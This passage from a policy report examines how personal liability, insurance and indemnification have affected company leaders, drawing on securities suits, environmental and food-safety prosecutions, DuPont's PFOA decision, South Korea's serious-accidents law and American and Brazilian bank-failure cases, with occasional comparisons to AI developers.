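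Black and colleagues conclude that well-insured outside directors face a serious risk of paying for poor oversight only in a "perfect storm". The company must be insolvent, the likely damages must exceed what it and its insurers can pay, the legal claim must be unusually strong, and some of the people most at fault must be rich enough to be worth pursuing. The legal claim is usually brought under a 1933 law on misleading statements in share offerings, which does not require proof of intent.

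Directors with little or no insurance face a different risk. They may be unable to afford a trial, even one they would win. Two directors of Ramtek, an uninsured computer graphics company, paid $300,000 between them to settle, plus their legal fees. A trial would have cost them more even if they had won.

Suits on behalf of bankrupt companies can be much more expensive. In a case that is not among the 13, five former outside directors of the shoe retailer Just for Feet paid $41.5 million to settle a bankruptcy trustee's claim. An earlier settlement with investors had used up all but $100,000 of the company's insurance for its leaders.

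Klausner, Hegland and Goforth (2013), in *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions*, later counted payments by officers as well as outside directors in suits that investors brought as a group. Among suits filed between 2006 and 2010, insurers paid the entire settlement in 58 per cent of cases and part of it in another 28 per cent. Officers contributed to 2 per cent of settlements and outside directors to none, though 18 per cent of the suits were still open. For suits filed between 2000 and 2005, officers contributed to 5.45 per cent of settlements and outside directors to 2 per cent (13 of 660). That is more than Black and colleagues found for those years, perhaps partly because some of the suits settled after their search ended.

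Individuals are more likely to pay personally when the company is bankrupt. Klausner and Hegland found that, in suits filed between 2000 and 2010, individuals contributed to 11 per cent of settlements involving bankrupt companies and 3 per cent of those involving solvent ones. Insurance therefore seems to protect leaders well even after their company fails. In nine of the 19 bankruptcy cases where individuals paid, insurers also contributed, covering an average of 73 per cent of the settlement.

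These counts mostly concern investors who lost money because of misleading statements. They include no catastrophe in which thousands of people died and the harm was many times larger than the company's assets and insurance. Such a case would meet two of the conditions for a perfect storm from the start, so the low payment rates probably understate how exposed a rich chief executive would be. The rates may still be a good guide to how hard it is to prove a case.

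Some officers who profited personally from misconduct have lost large sums. Senior officers at UnitedHealth, a health insurer, gave up about $930 million after a scandal over backdated stock options, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Size of D&O Settlements Exploding* (2014). Taking back a gain like this is easier than making a leader pay for harm to strangers.

Individuals also face penalties from regulators more often than they pay investors. Klausner, Hegland and Goforth compared 65 pairs of cases in which investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, pursued the same people for the same conduct. The SEC imposed a fine or a ban from leading public companies in 60 of them. An officer also paid towards the investors' settlement in only five of those 60.

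### Bans on insuring penalties

A regulator's fine deters a leader less if somebody else can pay it, so American and British financial regulators have banned some of these payments.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, does not let a bank buy insurance against civil penalties that federal regulators impose on its leaders, though the bank may insure their legal costs. In 2013 the FDIC told banks that the ban applied even if directors reimbursed the bank for the part of the premium that covered penalties, which suggests that some had tried this.

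In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) bars the firms it regulates from paying penalties it imposes on their employees or directors, and from arranging insurance to cover those penalties. Insurers are regulated firms too, so they may not pay out on such a policy. Firms can still insure the cost of defending an FCA case.

Both bans apply to penalties, so a leader can still have insurance against an injured person's claim for damages. The American rule restricts what a bank may buy, which leaves directors more room to buy a policy with their own money.

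Neither ban stops a company from paying its leaders more in advance, but the bans can still deter misconduct. Suppose a banker who obeys the rules has a 1 per cent chance of being fined $1 million by mistake, and one who breaks them has a 5 per cent chance of the same fine. A bank could add $10,000 to the salary to cover the risk of a mistake. The banker would keep that money either way, so breaking the rules would still add $40,000 to their expected fines. If the bank could reimburse the fine, the banker would lose nothing by breaking the rules.

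A bonus for taking the forbidden risk is more dangerous. If breaking the rules earned the banker an extra $50,000, the bonus would more than cover the added risk of a fine, even without reimbursement. In the earlier example of an AI release, a ban on insurance would not have stopped shareholders from offering such a bonus. To make the penalty effective, a regulator would also have to limit, or be able to take back, pay that rewards the dangerous decision.

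Bans also have costs. As Mullin and Snyder found, they can burden honest companies more than guilty ones when the company is solvent.

### Whether insurers make companies more careful

Insurance might reduce harm even though it protects leaders. An insurer that expects to pay for misconduct has reason to charge badly run companies more, require better controls or refuse to cover them. Cox (1997) pointed out in *Private Litigation and the Deterrence of Corporate Misconduct* that insurance otherwise shields the company and its employees from the consequences of misconduct.

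For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006), Baker and Griffith interviewed brokers, underwriters and others in the industry (Insurance Journal, 2007). They found that insurers did not monitor how companies were run while a policy was in force, and did not manage legal costs once someone sued. Insurers did vary their prices, but according to The D&O Diary's *Why Aren't D&O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors* (2006), the differences were too small to change companies' behaviour.

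Baker and Griffith attribute insurers' lack of supervision partly to managers choosing the insurance while shareholders pay for it. Managers want protection for themselves and have little reason to look for an insurer that would supervise them. Shareholders might prefer a stricter insurer, at least if the company could pay for the harm it caused, but if it could not, they too might prefer one that left the company alone.

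Another explanation, from Verstein (2022) in *Changing Guards*, is that insurers can ignore terrible management because they expect to recover their losses from the same company's later premiums. The paper proposes requiring companies to change insurers regularly, so that an insurer would have less chance to do this. That would not obviously help with a disaster that destroys the company, since there would be no later premiums anyway. An insurer that took the risk of such a disaster seriously would already have a reason to monitor the company, but its loss would still stop at the policy limit.

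More recent interviews suggest that insurers can change. Miazad (2024) found that insurers were beginning to monitor how boards handle climate change, and argues that they have more reason to because climate change threatens the insurance industry. A large AI disaster could also produce many claims at once, but insurers might respond by refusing to cover AI, which takes much less expertise than checking whether a developer is safe.

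Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for policies including directors' and officers' insurance that would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use, development or deployment of AI. A bank that uses a chatbot might be able to accept that clause, but an AI developer would lose nearly all the cover that matters to it. Meson reported in June 2026 that cyber insurers were adding questions about AI when companies renewed their policies, and that companies with poor controls could face higher premiums or less cover.

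Policies are private contracts, so it is hard to tell how many contain an AI exclusion or what the leading developers have agreed with their insurers. A policy that does not mention AI would generally treat a claim about AI like any other. In the example of the insolvent company, an exclusion would take $80 million away from the victims, but it would also stop the chief executive from using that money to pay for a settlement.

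Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, is more hopeful about insurance for the developers themselves. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs the carelessness that cover can encourage. Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies typically exclude. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure those risks, ideally through a single insurer they own jointly.

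Each developer would then share the cost of its competitors' accidents, which would give all of them a reason to insist on precautions. Unlike a court, the insurer could also act before anyone was hurt. But it would need the power to refuse cover to one of its own owners, and it could not pay for a $2 trillion disaster.

### What data would show who bears the loss

Nobody publishes a full record of who pays. Black and colleagues found that even lawyers familiar with a case sometimes thought directors had paid when an insurer or the company had. Klausner, Hegland and Goforth could find out what insurers had paid in only 81 per cent of the settlements they studied. Courts could fill much of this gap by requiring every settlement to state how much each defendant, insurer and investor paid, and whether anyone later reimbursed them.

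Researchers would also need the insurance policies and pay contracts to determine who pays in the end. A chief executive who pays $5 million after receiving a $10 million bonus for accepting the risk has not borne a net loss. The size of any separate Side A policy would show how much of a leader's wealth was at risk before anyone sued.

Payments in court cases also leave out the damage to a leader's career, which may be the largest loss. In a hypothetical example from Cox, a manager caught fixing prices pays a $50,000 fine but loses $1.15 million in future earnings. Neither insurance nor indemnification normally covers this loss. A study could measure it by following leaders' jobs, pay and shareholdings for ten years after a disaster and comparing them with those of similar leaders whose companies had no disaster.

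The most useful cases would involve companies that went bankrupt after killing or injuring people. The existing counts contain very little about these companies, and their directors' and officers' insurance often excludes claims by the injured people themselves.

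## How individual liability has worked in environmental and safety law

In several environmental, food and workplace safety cases, a company went bankrupt after harming people and the authorities then pursued its leaders. The rules in these areas are often harsher on leaders than the Caremark duty. In some prosecutions, the government does not have to prove bad faith, or even that the leader knew about the violation. Leaders can also be sent to prison, and neither the company nor an insurer can take on that penalty for them.

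### Convicting an officer who should have prevented a violation

The responsible corporate officer doctrine began with Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. The government charged him and the company with shipping mislabelled and substandard drugs, which was a crime whether or not anyone knew about the defects. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943. It reasoned that a company can act only through people, so anyone with "a responsible share" in an unlawful shipment commits the offence. The Court did not define who has such a share, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

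The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the test in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In 1971 it found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and some were still there the following March. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates".

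Under the ruling, the government must prove that a violation happened, that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent it or promptly correct it, and that the officer failed to do so. A job title alone is not enough to convict. If the officer produces evidence that they were "powerless" to prevent the violation, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power to prevent it. Relying on subordinates did not help Park, because the 1970 letter had warned him that his system was not working. The court thought a president could keep rodents out of 16 warehouses, though it accepted that nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops.

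Three justices dissented because they thought the trial judge had told the jury little more than to convict Park if he was responsible. They agreed with the standard, which they described as negligence. A chief executive who never heard about a missing safety check could therefore be guilty if a statute of this kind required the check and a careful executive would have made sure it happened, though the same executive would probably win under Caremark.

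The early penalties were small. Dotterweich was fined $500 on each of three counts and put on probation for 60 days, and Park was fined a total of $250. But prison was possible, and in 1943 a federal appeals court upheld a three-month sentence for the president of an egg company.

The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) also concerned eggs. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Tests had found salmonella in its hens and barns increasingly often since 2006, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. About 56,000 Americans fell ill from the eggs in 2010, by an official estimate. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and the trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

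The government had conceded that nobody at the company knew the eggs were contaminated when they were sold. The appeals court upheld the DeCosters' prison sentences two to one. The majority relied on a finding that the DeCosters "knew or should have known" about the risks and the remedies, and one of the majority judges wrote separately that the doctrine always requires negligence. The dissenting judge thought the Constitution forbade imprisoning people without guilty knowledge. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so it has not settled whether prosecutors must prove negligence.

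The majority accepted a conviction without proof of knowledge partly because the penalty was "relatively small". The maximum for a first offence was a year in prison, and the conviction did not make the DeCosters felons. This limits how much the doctrine can help with catastrophes, because the easier it is to convict a leader, the less severely a court can punish them without raising constitutional problems. A $100,000 fine would not have stopped the chief executive in the earlier AI release example, who expected to gain $140 million, though three months in prison might have.

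### Pollution and the cost of cleaning it up

The Clean Water Act adopts the doctrine by including "any responsible corporate officer" among the persons who can commit its crimes, but it still requires some fault. A negligent first offence carries up to one year in prison, and a knowing one up to three years. Knowingly putting someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury carries up to 15 years.

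In *United States v. Iverson* (1998), a federal appeals court held that an officer with authority over the activity that causes the pollution is responsible, even if they never use that authority. The jury still had to find that Iverson, a company president, knew about the discharges. A year later, in *United States v. Hanousek*, the same court held that ordinary carelessness was enough for the negligence offence. Edward Hanousek, a middle manager who supervised work on an Alaskan railway, was at home when a worker's digger hit an oil pipeline. He was convicted for his own failure to protect the pipeline and received six months in prison.

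The Superfund statute of 1980 makes several groups pay to clean up hazardous waste, generally without proof that they were careless. These groups include whoever operated the site when the waste was dumped and whoever arranged for its disposal. The statute can make a company's officers liable even after the company no longer exists.

In 1971 NEPACCO, a small chemical company in Missouri, had 85 drums of waste buried on a nearby farm, some of it containing the poison dioxin. The company sold its assets in 1974, years before the government sued. In 1986 a federal appeals court held its vice-president, John Lee, personally liable for clean-up costs because he had supervised the plant and arranged the disposal himself. The trial judge had treated the plant as the contaminated site and the company's leaders as its operators. The appeals court rejected that reasoning because the waste was at the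 farm, which they did not operate.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a parent company, the Supreme Court defined an operator as a person or company that manages, directs or carries out work specifically related to pollution, such as disposing of waste or deciding how to comply with environmental rules. Courts have applied the same test to officers. A chief executive who puts off repairing a leaking tank could be an operator, while one who only approves the plant's annual budget probably could not. The test is close to the ordinary rule on taking part in a tort, except that it requires no proof of carelessness. Directors' and officers' insurance usually excludes pollution, so officers are more likely to have to pay from their own savings.

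### Leaders of companies that could not pay

The best-known cases ended very differently.

| Company and harm | Could the company pay? | Case against its people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Industries: chemical spill, 2014 | No | Negligent pollution and related offences | Two executives got 30 days in prison and $20,000 fines |
| Peanut Corporation of America: salmonella, 2008–09 | No | Fraud and knowingly selling contaminated food | Chief executive got 28 years in prison |
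| Northstar Aerospace: polluted groundwater | No | Clean-up order without proof of fault | Former directors and officers paid C$4.75 million |
| W. R. Grace: asbestos mining | Already in bankruptcy | Knowing endangerment and conspiracy | Acquittals and dropped charges |
| BP: Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Yes | Manslaughter, pollution and obstruction | Nobody went to prison |
| Massey Energy: mine explosion, 2010 | Yes | Conspiracy to break safety rules, and misleading investors | Chief executive got one year in prison and a $250,000 fine |

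Freedom Industries stored chemicals beside the Elk River in West Virginia. In January 2014 about 10,000 gallons of a coal-cleaning chemical leaked from a corroded tank, and about 300,000 people could not use their tap water for days. The company filed for bankruptcy eight days later. Its president, Gary Southern, pleaded guilty to three pollution offences, and prosecutors dropped charges of fraud in the bankruptcy. The court fined him $20,000, about a quarter of 1 per cent of his wealth, which an FBI affidavit put at nearly $8 million. Two other former owners received fines of $20,000 and probation.

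Prosecutors could easily hold these leaders liable because they only had to prove negligence. But the fines did almost nothing for the people without water. Most of their compensation came from a settlement worth up to $151 million with the local water utility and the chemical's manufacturer, both of which could pay.

The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut products to food manufacturers across the country. A salmonella outbreak from those products caused 714 confirmed illnesses and was linked to nine deaths, and the company went into liquidation in February 2009. The government had evidence that its chief executive, Stewart Parnell, and others had shipped products they knew were contaminated and sent customers false laboratory results, so it charged Parnell with felonies that required proof of intent. His 28-year sentence was more than a hundred times longer than Jack DeCoster's. The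 deaths account for some of that difference, but most of it probably comes from the proof that Parnell acted knowingly.

Parnell's case is the clearest evidence that a leader can lose far more than money after a company has failed. It is less useful for judging how the law would treat a leader who studied a large risk, disclosed it and went ahead, because that leader would not have committed Parnell's crimes.

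Northstar Aerospace made aircraft parts in Cambridge, Ontario, where an industrial degreaser from its factory had spread through the groundwater beneath nearby homes. The company became insolvent in 2012 and stopped paying for the clean-up. Ontario's environment ministry then ordered the company's former directors and officers to take over the clean-up. Provincial law allows such orders against anyone who manages or controls the business, or once did, without proof that they caused the pollution.

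The former leaders appealed, but they had to pay for the work while they waited for a hearing. They settled in October 2013 for C$4.75 million, before the tribunal decided whether the order was justified. Of these cases, this one comes closest to making leaders pay for harm their company could not pay for. The money also went towards repairing the damage.

However, nobody had found that any of these people were careless. An Ontario director who sees that a company with pollution to clean up is running short of money now has good reason to make it set aside funds for the work, as Glynn would hope. They also have good reason to refuse the job. Resigning later offers little protection because the law covers former managers.

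### Prosecutions that failed or ended lightly

W. R. Grace mined asbestos-contaminated vermiculite in Libby, Montana, for decades, and asbestos claims drove it into bankruptcy in 2001. In February 2005 a grand jury indicted the company and seven current and former executives for knowingly endangering the town's residents and hiding what they knew about the health effects. Mullin and Snyder used the case as their main example of an alleged crime that profits the company, and quoted an official who called the indictment one of the most significant in the history of environmental crime.

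One of the seven executives died before trial. In May 2009 a jury acquitted Grace and three of the executives, and prosecutors dropped the charges against the other three. Many people in Libby had died of asbestos disease, but that did not prove that particular executives had committed the crimes charged. The mine had closed in 1990, the same year Congress created the offence of knowing endangerment by air pollution, so prosecutors had to build much of their case on what happened afterwards.

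The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in April 2010 and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and agreed to pay $4 billion to settle the criminal case. Prosecutors brought the most serious individual charges against Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, BP's two supervisors on the rig. Courts dismissed some of the manslaughter charges, and prosecutors dropped the rest in 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received ten months' probation, while a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence.

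A jury also acquitted David Rainey, a BP vice-president, of lying to investigators about the size of the spill. He was the most senior person the government charged. The people who set BP's budgets and safety priorities never faced trial, perhaps because it was much easier to connect the supervisors to specific decisions on the night of the explosion.

Don Blankenship, the chief executive of Massey Energy, is the exception. An explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners in April 2010. Blankenship received frequent reports on the mine's production and recorded many of his phone calls, so prosecutors had unusually good evidence of what he knew. In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules. He served a year in prison, the maximum for the offence.

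The jury acquitted Blankenship of the more serious charges, that he had misled investors and regulators about safety after the explosion. Those charges carried up to 30 years in prison, a much longer maximum than for conspiring to break the safety rules. A Delaware court also ordered Massey's new owner to keep paying Blankenship's defence costs.

In these cases, what prosecutors could prove about a particular person seems to have mattered much more than whether the company was bankrupt. Grace's executives went free although the company was in bankruptcy, while Massey's chief executive went to prison although the company was solvent. The Northstar order did not require proof of fault, but it could only require a clean-up.

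### Why polluting paid at DuPont

All of these cases began with harm that somebody noticed. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) studied a decision whose effects stayed hidden for much longer. DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA does not break down in the environment and accumulates in human blood. By 1981 the company had learned of a study linking PFOA to birth defects in rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven exposed workers and found that two had defects of the eyes or nostrils. In 1984 it discovered PFOA in local drinking water.

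The heads of DuPont's business units met that May to choose between stopping production, continuing with an incinerator to reduce emissions, and continuing without one. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives decided to continue without the incinerator, and the company later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales used DuPont's internal documents to compare building an incinerator in 1984 with not building one. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total at 1984 values. Without it, the pollution would do at least $369 million of harm to the health of 70,000 people living nearby. Even on that estimate, which covers only six diseases and leaves out environmental damage, the incinerator was clearly worth building.

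The important figure for DuPont's shareholders was how much the company might have to pay. By 2017 it had paid or committed about $1.1 billion in fines, settlements, health studies and medical monitoring. But most of this came more than 20 years after the decision, and interest rates in 1984 were close to 10 per cent. Shapira and Zingales calculate that the whole sum was worth only about $100 million in 1984. Spending $18.8 million to avoid it made financial sense only if the chance of getting caught was above 19 per cent.

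They think the executives probably put the chance lower. The government relied on chemical companies to report dangers themselves, and few did. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, companies sent in 11,000, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. DuPont's secret came out only after a farmer's cattle died beside its landfill and the family happened to find a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files.

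The 19 per cent figure is calculated as if DuPont had foreseen exactly what it would pay by 2017, and it excludes lost reputation and later claims. The later claims may change the figure less than their size suggests. In 2023 DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay $1.185 billion to American water systems over PFOA and similar chemicals. Discounted in the same way, this settlement adds only about $31 million to the 1984 cost and would lower the break-even chance to about 14 per cent.

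The DuPont executives who made the decision did well. Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage from 1984 to 2015 for the executives named in the documents and found that only the chief medical officer, whose department the others had overruled, was linked to the scandal. By 2003, when the press began paying serious attention, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired, and the press did not connect the other ten with PFOA. The Waitzers note that the executives responsible were not part of the eventual settlements.

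DuPont could pay its fines, so it was not judgment-proof, but the delay had a similar effect because it made a huge liability look small to the people deciding. Delay would weaken personal liability too. For an executive in 1984, a 19 per cent chance of paying a $10 million fine in 2017 would have had an expected cost of about $87,000 at the same interest rate, and only if the executive expected to live that long.

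It is also unclear what crime the executives could have committed by choosing to keep polluting. The main law on toxic chemicals presumed that substances already in use by 1976 were safe, so no rule limited PFOA the way food law banned contaminated eggs. DuPont did have to report substantial risks, and in 2005 it paid $16.5 million to settle the EPA's claim that it had failed to disclose information. A personal penalty for hiding the birth defects or the contaminated water could have applied to the executives in the early 1980s, while they were still working.

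But a harsher penalty might have made them more secretive. DuPont already had a lawyer teach employees how to avoid leaving written evidence about PFOA, so Shapira and Zingales put more weight on getting information out of companies than on heavier penalties. They propose strengthening directors' duty to monitor such dangers and letting insiders sue polluters on the government's behalf. In similar schemes, insiders who sue receive a share of the money recovered.

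### Whether prosecutions deter anyone else

A conviction shows that the law can reach a company leader, but not how many other leaders took precautions, such as repairing a tank or testing eggs, because of the case. *Prosecuting Individuals Under the Clean Water Act* (2023) still described the deterrent effect of criminal prosecution as an open empirical question.

Brickey (2001) found that environmental prosecutors gave priority to people who knowingly operated outside the regulatory system or deliberately deceived regulators. Other executives might reasonably conclude that they are unlikely to be prosecuted as long as they hold a permit and do not lie. The number of prosecutions is hard to interpret by itself, since a rise could mean either more crime or more enforcement.

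The best measurement so far comes from South Korea, where workers die in accidents more often than in western Europe. Its Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022. According to the International Bar Association's *Country Updates* (2024), chief executives and other top managers can face prison and fines of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000) if a serious accident happens and the company's safety system was inadequate. At first the Act covered only businesses with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth more than 5 billion won.

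The Act left out smaller businesses, so Park, Woo and Lee could use national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023 to check whether injuries, diseases and deaths changed more in the businesses it covered. They found no statistically significant nationwide reduction in injuries or deaths. Disease rates fell significantly in construction, but this is weak evidence that the Act worked. Many occupational diseases take years to develop, and a study that looks at several outcomes in several industries is likely to find an occasional difference by chance.

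The result is disappointing for supporters of personal liability, but the study could have missed a moderate effect because two years is a short time and fatal accidents are rare. Smaller businesses also knew that the Act would soon cover them. If they improved safety in advance, the comparison would understate the Act's effect.

Simple counts of deaths are even harder to interpret. Kang (2022), in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*, reports that the death rate fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, before the Act began. Deaths fell again in 2023, but a labour ministry official quoted in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites* attributed the overall decline to workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, which the Act did not yet cover. Bizhankook also reported that the number of building projects started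 fell by about 24 per cent that year, so there were fewer construction sites where accidents could happen.

Korean courts have sometimes acquitted company leaders or reduced their sentences. In February 2026 a court acquitted the chairman of Sampyo Industries over a quarry collapse that happened two days after the Act took effect. The company had a separate chief executive with a safety department and budget, and the court found no proof that the chairman had made the decisions that caused the collapse. In April an appeals court cut the sentence of the head of Aricell from 15 years to four. A fire at Aricell, a battery maker, had killed 23 people. Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* reported that prosecutors had appealed both rulings.

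The Sampyo ruling gives a controlling owner a reason to hand safety to someone else and stay out of it. American law gives less protection to a leader who does this, because Park could not use his reliance on subordinates as a defense once he had been warned. Korean companies may also be misdirecting their safety efforts. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quotes a complaint that staff on work sites were busy producing paperwork to protect the chief executive. Some of that paperwork may improve safety, but accident figures alone cannot show which records do.

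Korea could still provide a better test. Researchers could compare businesses that had slightly fewer than 50 employees with those that had slightly more, since they should be alike in most other ways. They would need to check whether companies had kept their staff below 50 to avoid the Act. They could also look for a change after January 2024, when the Act expanded to most smaller businesses.

An experiment would be more convincing. A regulator could choose several thousand plants, write to the chief executives of a random half to explain their personal liability, and then inspect every plant without warning. If inspectors normally find serious violations at 20 per cent of plants, the study would need about 1,450 plants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 16 per cent. Counting disasters instead would be impractical, because if one plant in a thousand has a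 disaster each year, the study would need about 47,000 plants in each group to detect even a halving of the risk within a year.

The letters would test only whether reminding leaders of their liability changes what they do. To test the liability itself, researchers would need a law that took effect at different times in different places, with the same inspections before and after. They would also need to know what each company and its leaders owned. If personal liability makes up for a company's inability to pay, violations should fall most at companies with few assets and rich leaders.

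## How individual liability has worked in banking and finance

A bank with $100 billion in loans and bonds might have only $8 billion of its owners' money and owe the other $92 billion to depositors and other creditors. If it loses $12 billion, the owners lose their $8 billion and other people lose the other $4 billion. Much of that $4 billion usually falls on a deposit insurance fund, which then charges the surviving banks more. The owners therefore have too little reason to avoid a loss big enough to make the bank fail. Lawmakers have tried to fix this since the nineteenth century by making bankers liable with their own money, and more recently by taking back their pay or threatening them with prison.

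Banking should be a relatively easy test for personal liability. The harm is a sum of money, and when a bank fails, a public agency normally takes over the bank's records and its right to sue its leaders. The agency does not have to persuade the old board to sue, as shareholders do in a derivative suit.

### Bankers who had less to lose

Some of the best evidence that liability changes how leaders behave comes from a change in marriage law. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Traditionally, a husband gained control of much of the property his wife brought to the marriage, so his creditors could take it. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws changed.

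Suppose two bankers ran otherwise identical banks and each had $20,000. Each married a woman with $10,000, one before the law and one after it. If their banks failed and left them with large debts, the first household could lose $30,000 and the second only $20,000.

Koudijs and colleagues found that banks whose managers had married after a law that reduced their personal liability borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most.

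The study is more convincing because the difference in risk-taking grew with the amount of protection. Bankers who married later may have been younger and might have taken more risks anyway, but age alone would not easily explain that pattern. Some of the extra risk could also have been useful, since a bank can be too cautious, but fraudulent loans and hidden losses are hard to defend that way.

The study is also more informative than a count of disasters, because a bank can take too much risk for years without failing. Measures such as borrowing and bad loans show the risk before a crisis.

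It is less clear how far the result applies to leaders who own a lot of their company. Bankers could face personal losses as shareholders as well as managers. Shareholders in a failed national bank (one with a federal charter) could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. This "double liability" did not depend on fault, and directors' and officers' insurance did not yet exist. A modern rule that requires proof of gross negligence and lets an insurer pay would probably have a weaker effect.

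The deterrent effect of personal liability also depends on how much the leader stands to gain. The risk of losing a house and savings might well outweigh a banker's profit from a risky loan, but the founder in the earlier AI release example, who owned 10 per cent of the company, would have gone ahead even if certain to pay a $500 million penalty. The New England result probably applies best to executives with modest shareholdings and substantial wealth elsewhere.

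Other historical studies point in a similar direction but are harder to interpret. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* finds that double liability was associated with fewer, larger shareholdings, and that its introduction changed how much banks in New York and Pennsylvania borrowed. Liability can therefore change who owns a bank as well as what its owners do. In *Bankers' Skin-in-the-game and Bank Risk-Taking*, Mulder and Koudijs (2024) used securities issued by a large Dutch bank to study what happens when bankers have more of their own money at stake. Richardson, commenting on that work, summarised the finding as better risk management, but cautioned that this depends on what counts as better and on the study's assumptions about cause and effect.

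### Freezing a banker's assets in Brazil

Brazil has an unusually severe modern rule. Under a 1974 law, the managers of a failed financial institution can be liable to its creditors for losses incurred while they were in charge. Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025) notes that a 1997 law makes those who control the institution jointly liable too, and provides for freezing their assets. Joint liability means creditors can pursue any one of them for the whole amount.

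Brazilian lawyers disagree about whether managers are liable without fault. Decisions of the country's Superior Court of Justice have outlined a middle position, in which managers are liable unless they prove that they acted properly. Putting the burden of proof on managers would help where a failure has many causes and the defendants understand it best.

A lawsuit can take years, which gives a banker time to spend money or move it to relatives. To prevent this, Brazilian authorities can freeze a banker's assets before liability is decided. The central bank put Banco Master into liquidation in November 2025, after police arrested its owner, Daniel Vorcaro, according to bne IntelliNews' *Brazil confronts bank failure* (2025). *Brazil's Banco Master Collapses*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the assets of the bank's controllers and former executives were frozen at the same time.

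The rule may leave an innocent manager unable to use their savings for years. It is also hard to tell whether it makes Brazilian banks safer, because nobody can observe any failures it has prevented. Banco Master's collapse shows only that it does not prevent every failure.

### What the American deposit insurer has recovered

When an American bank fails, the FDIC usually becomes its receiver, taking over the bank's assets and legal claims. A 1989 federal law (12 U.S.C. § 1821(k)) lets the FDIC sue the bank's directors and officers for gross negligence, as defined by state law, or for worse conduct.

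The US Supreme Court held in *Atherton v. FDIC* (1997) that a state can let the FDIC sue a bank's leaders for ordinary carelessness, but cannot protect leaders who were grossly negligent. Gross negligence is much easier to prove than the bad faith that Caremark requires, and a clause in the bank's charter cannot remove liability for it.

*Legal Claims and Administrative Enforcement Proceedings 2008–2013 Banking Crisis* (Arni, Butler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the FDIC used this power to pursue directors or officers of 207 of the 539 insured banks that failed between 2007 and 2020. It filed 111 lawsuits and recovered $1.33 billion from its claims against these leaders, an average of about $6.4 million for each of the 207 banks.

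The recoveries from leaders covered less than 2 per cent of the roughly $73 billion that bank failures between 2008 and 2013 cost the deposit insurance fund. The FDIC recovered more, $1.97 billion, from claims over mortgage securities that the failed banks had bought. The defendants in those cases were typically large investment banks, which could still pay.

The FDIC's largest case against bank leaders after 2008 involved Washington Mutual, a mortgage lender with $307 billion in assets that failed in September 2008. The FDIC accused three of the bank's executives of gross negligence and sought $900 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Washington Mutual bank execs said to settle FDIC lawsuit* (2011). In December 2011, the FDIC announced a $64.7 million settlement. Insurers paid $39.6 million, and the executives provided the rest, almost entirely by giving up claims to pay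 they had not yet received (FDIC, 2011).

| Executive | Unpaid severance, retirement or bonus claims | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Kerry Killinger, chief executive | $7.47m | $275,000 |
| Stephen Rotella, chief operating officer | $11.46m | $100,000 |
| David Schneider, head of home lending | $5.79m | $50,000 |

The cash came to $425,000, less than 1 per cent of the settlement and about 0.05 per cent of what the FDIC had sought. The claims to unpaid wages and benefits may have been worth less than their face value, because the executives would have had to collect them from the bank's bankrupt parent company.

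In *Statement by Senator Carl Levin on Settlement of Claims Against Washington Mutual*, Levin (2011) complained that insurance and indemnity clauses had shielded the executives after years of bonuses. An FDIC official, quoted in *Washington Mutual executives set to settle financial crisis lawsuit* (Popper, 2011), explained that the agency did not want to "spend a lot of money and end up without a whole lot". The suit had also named two of the executives' wives over property transfers, and the settlement released them. A leader's family can still hold wealth that creditors struggle to reach, as it did in New England.

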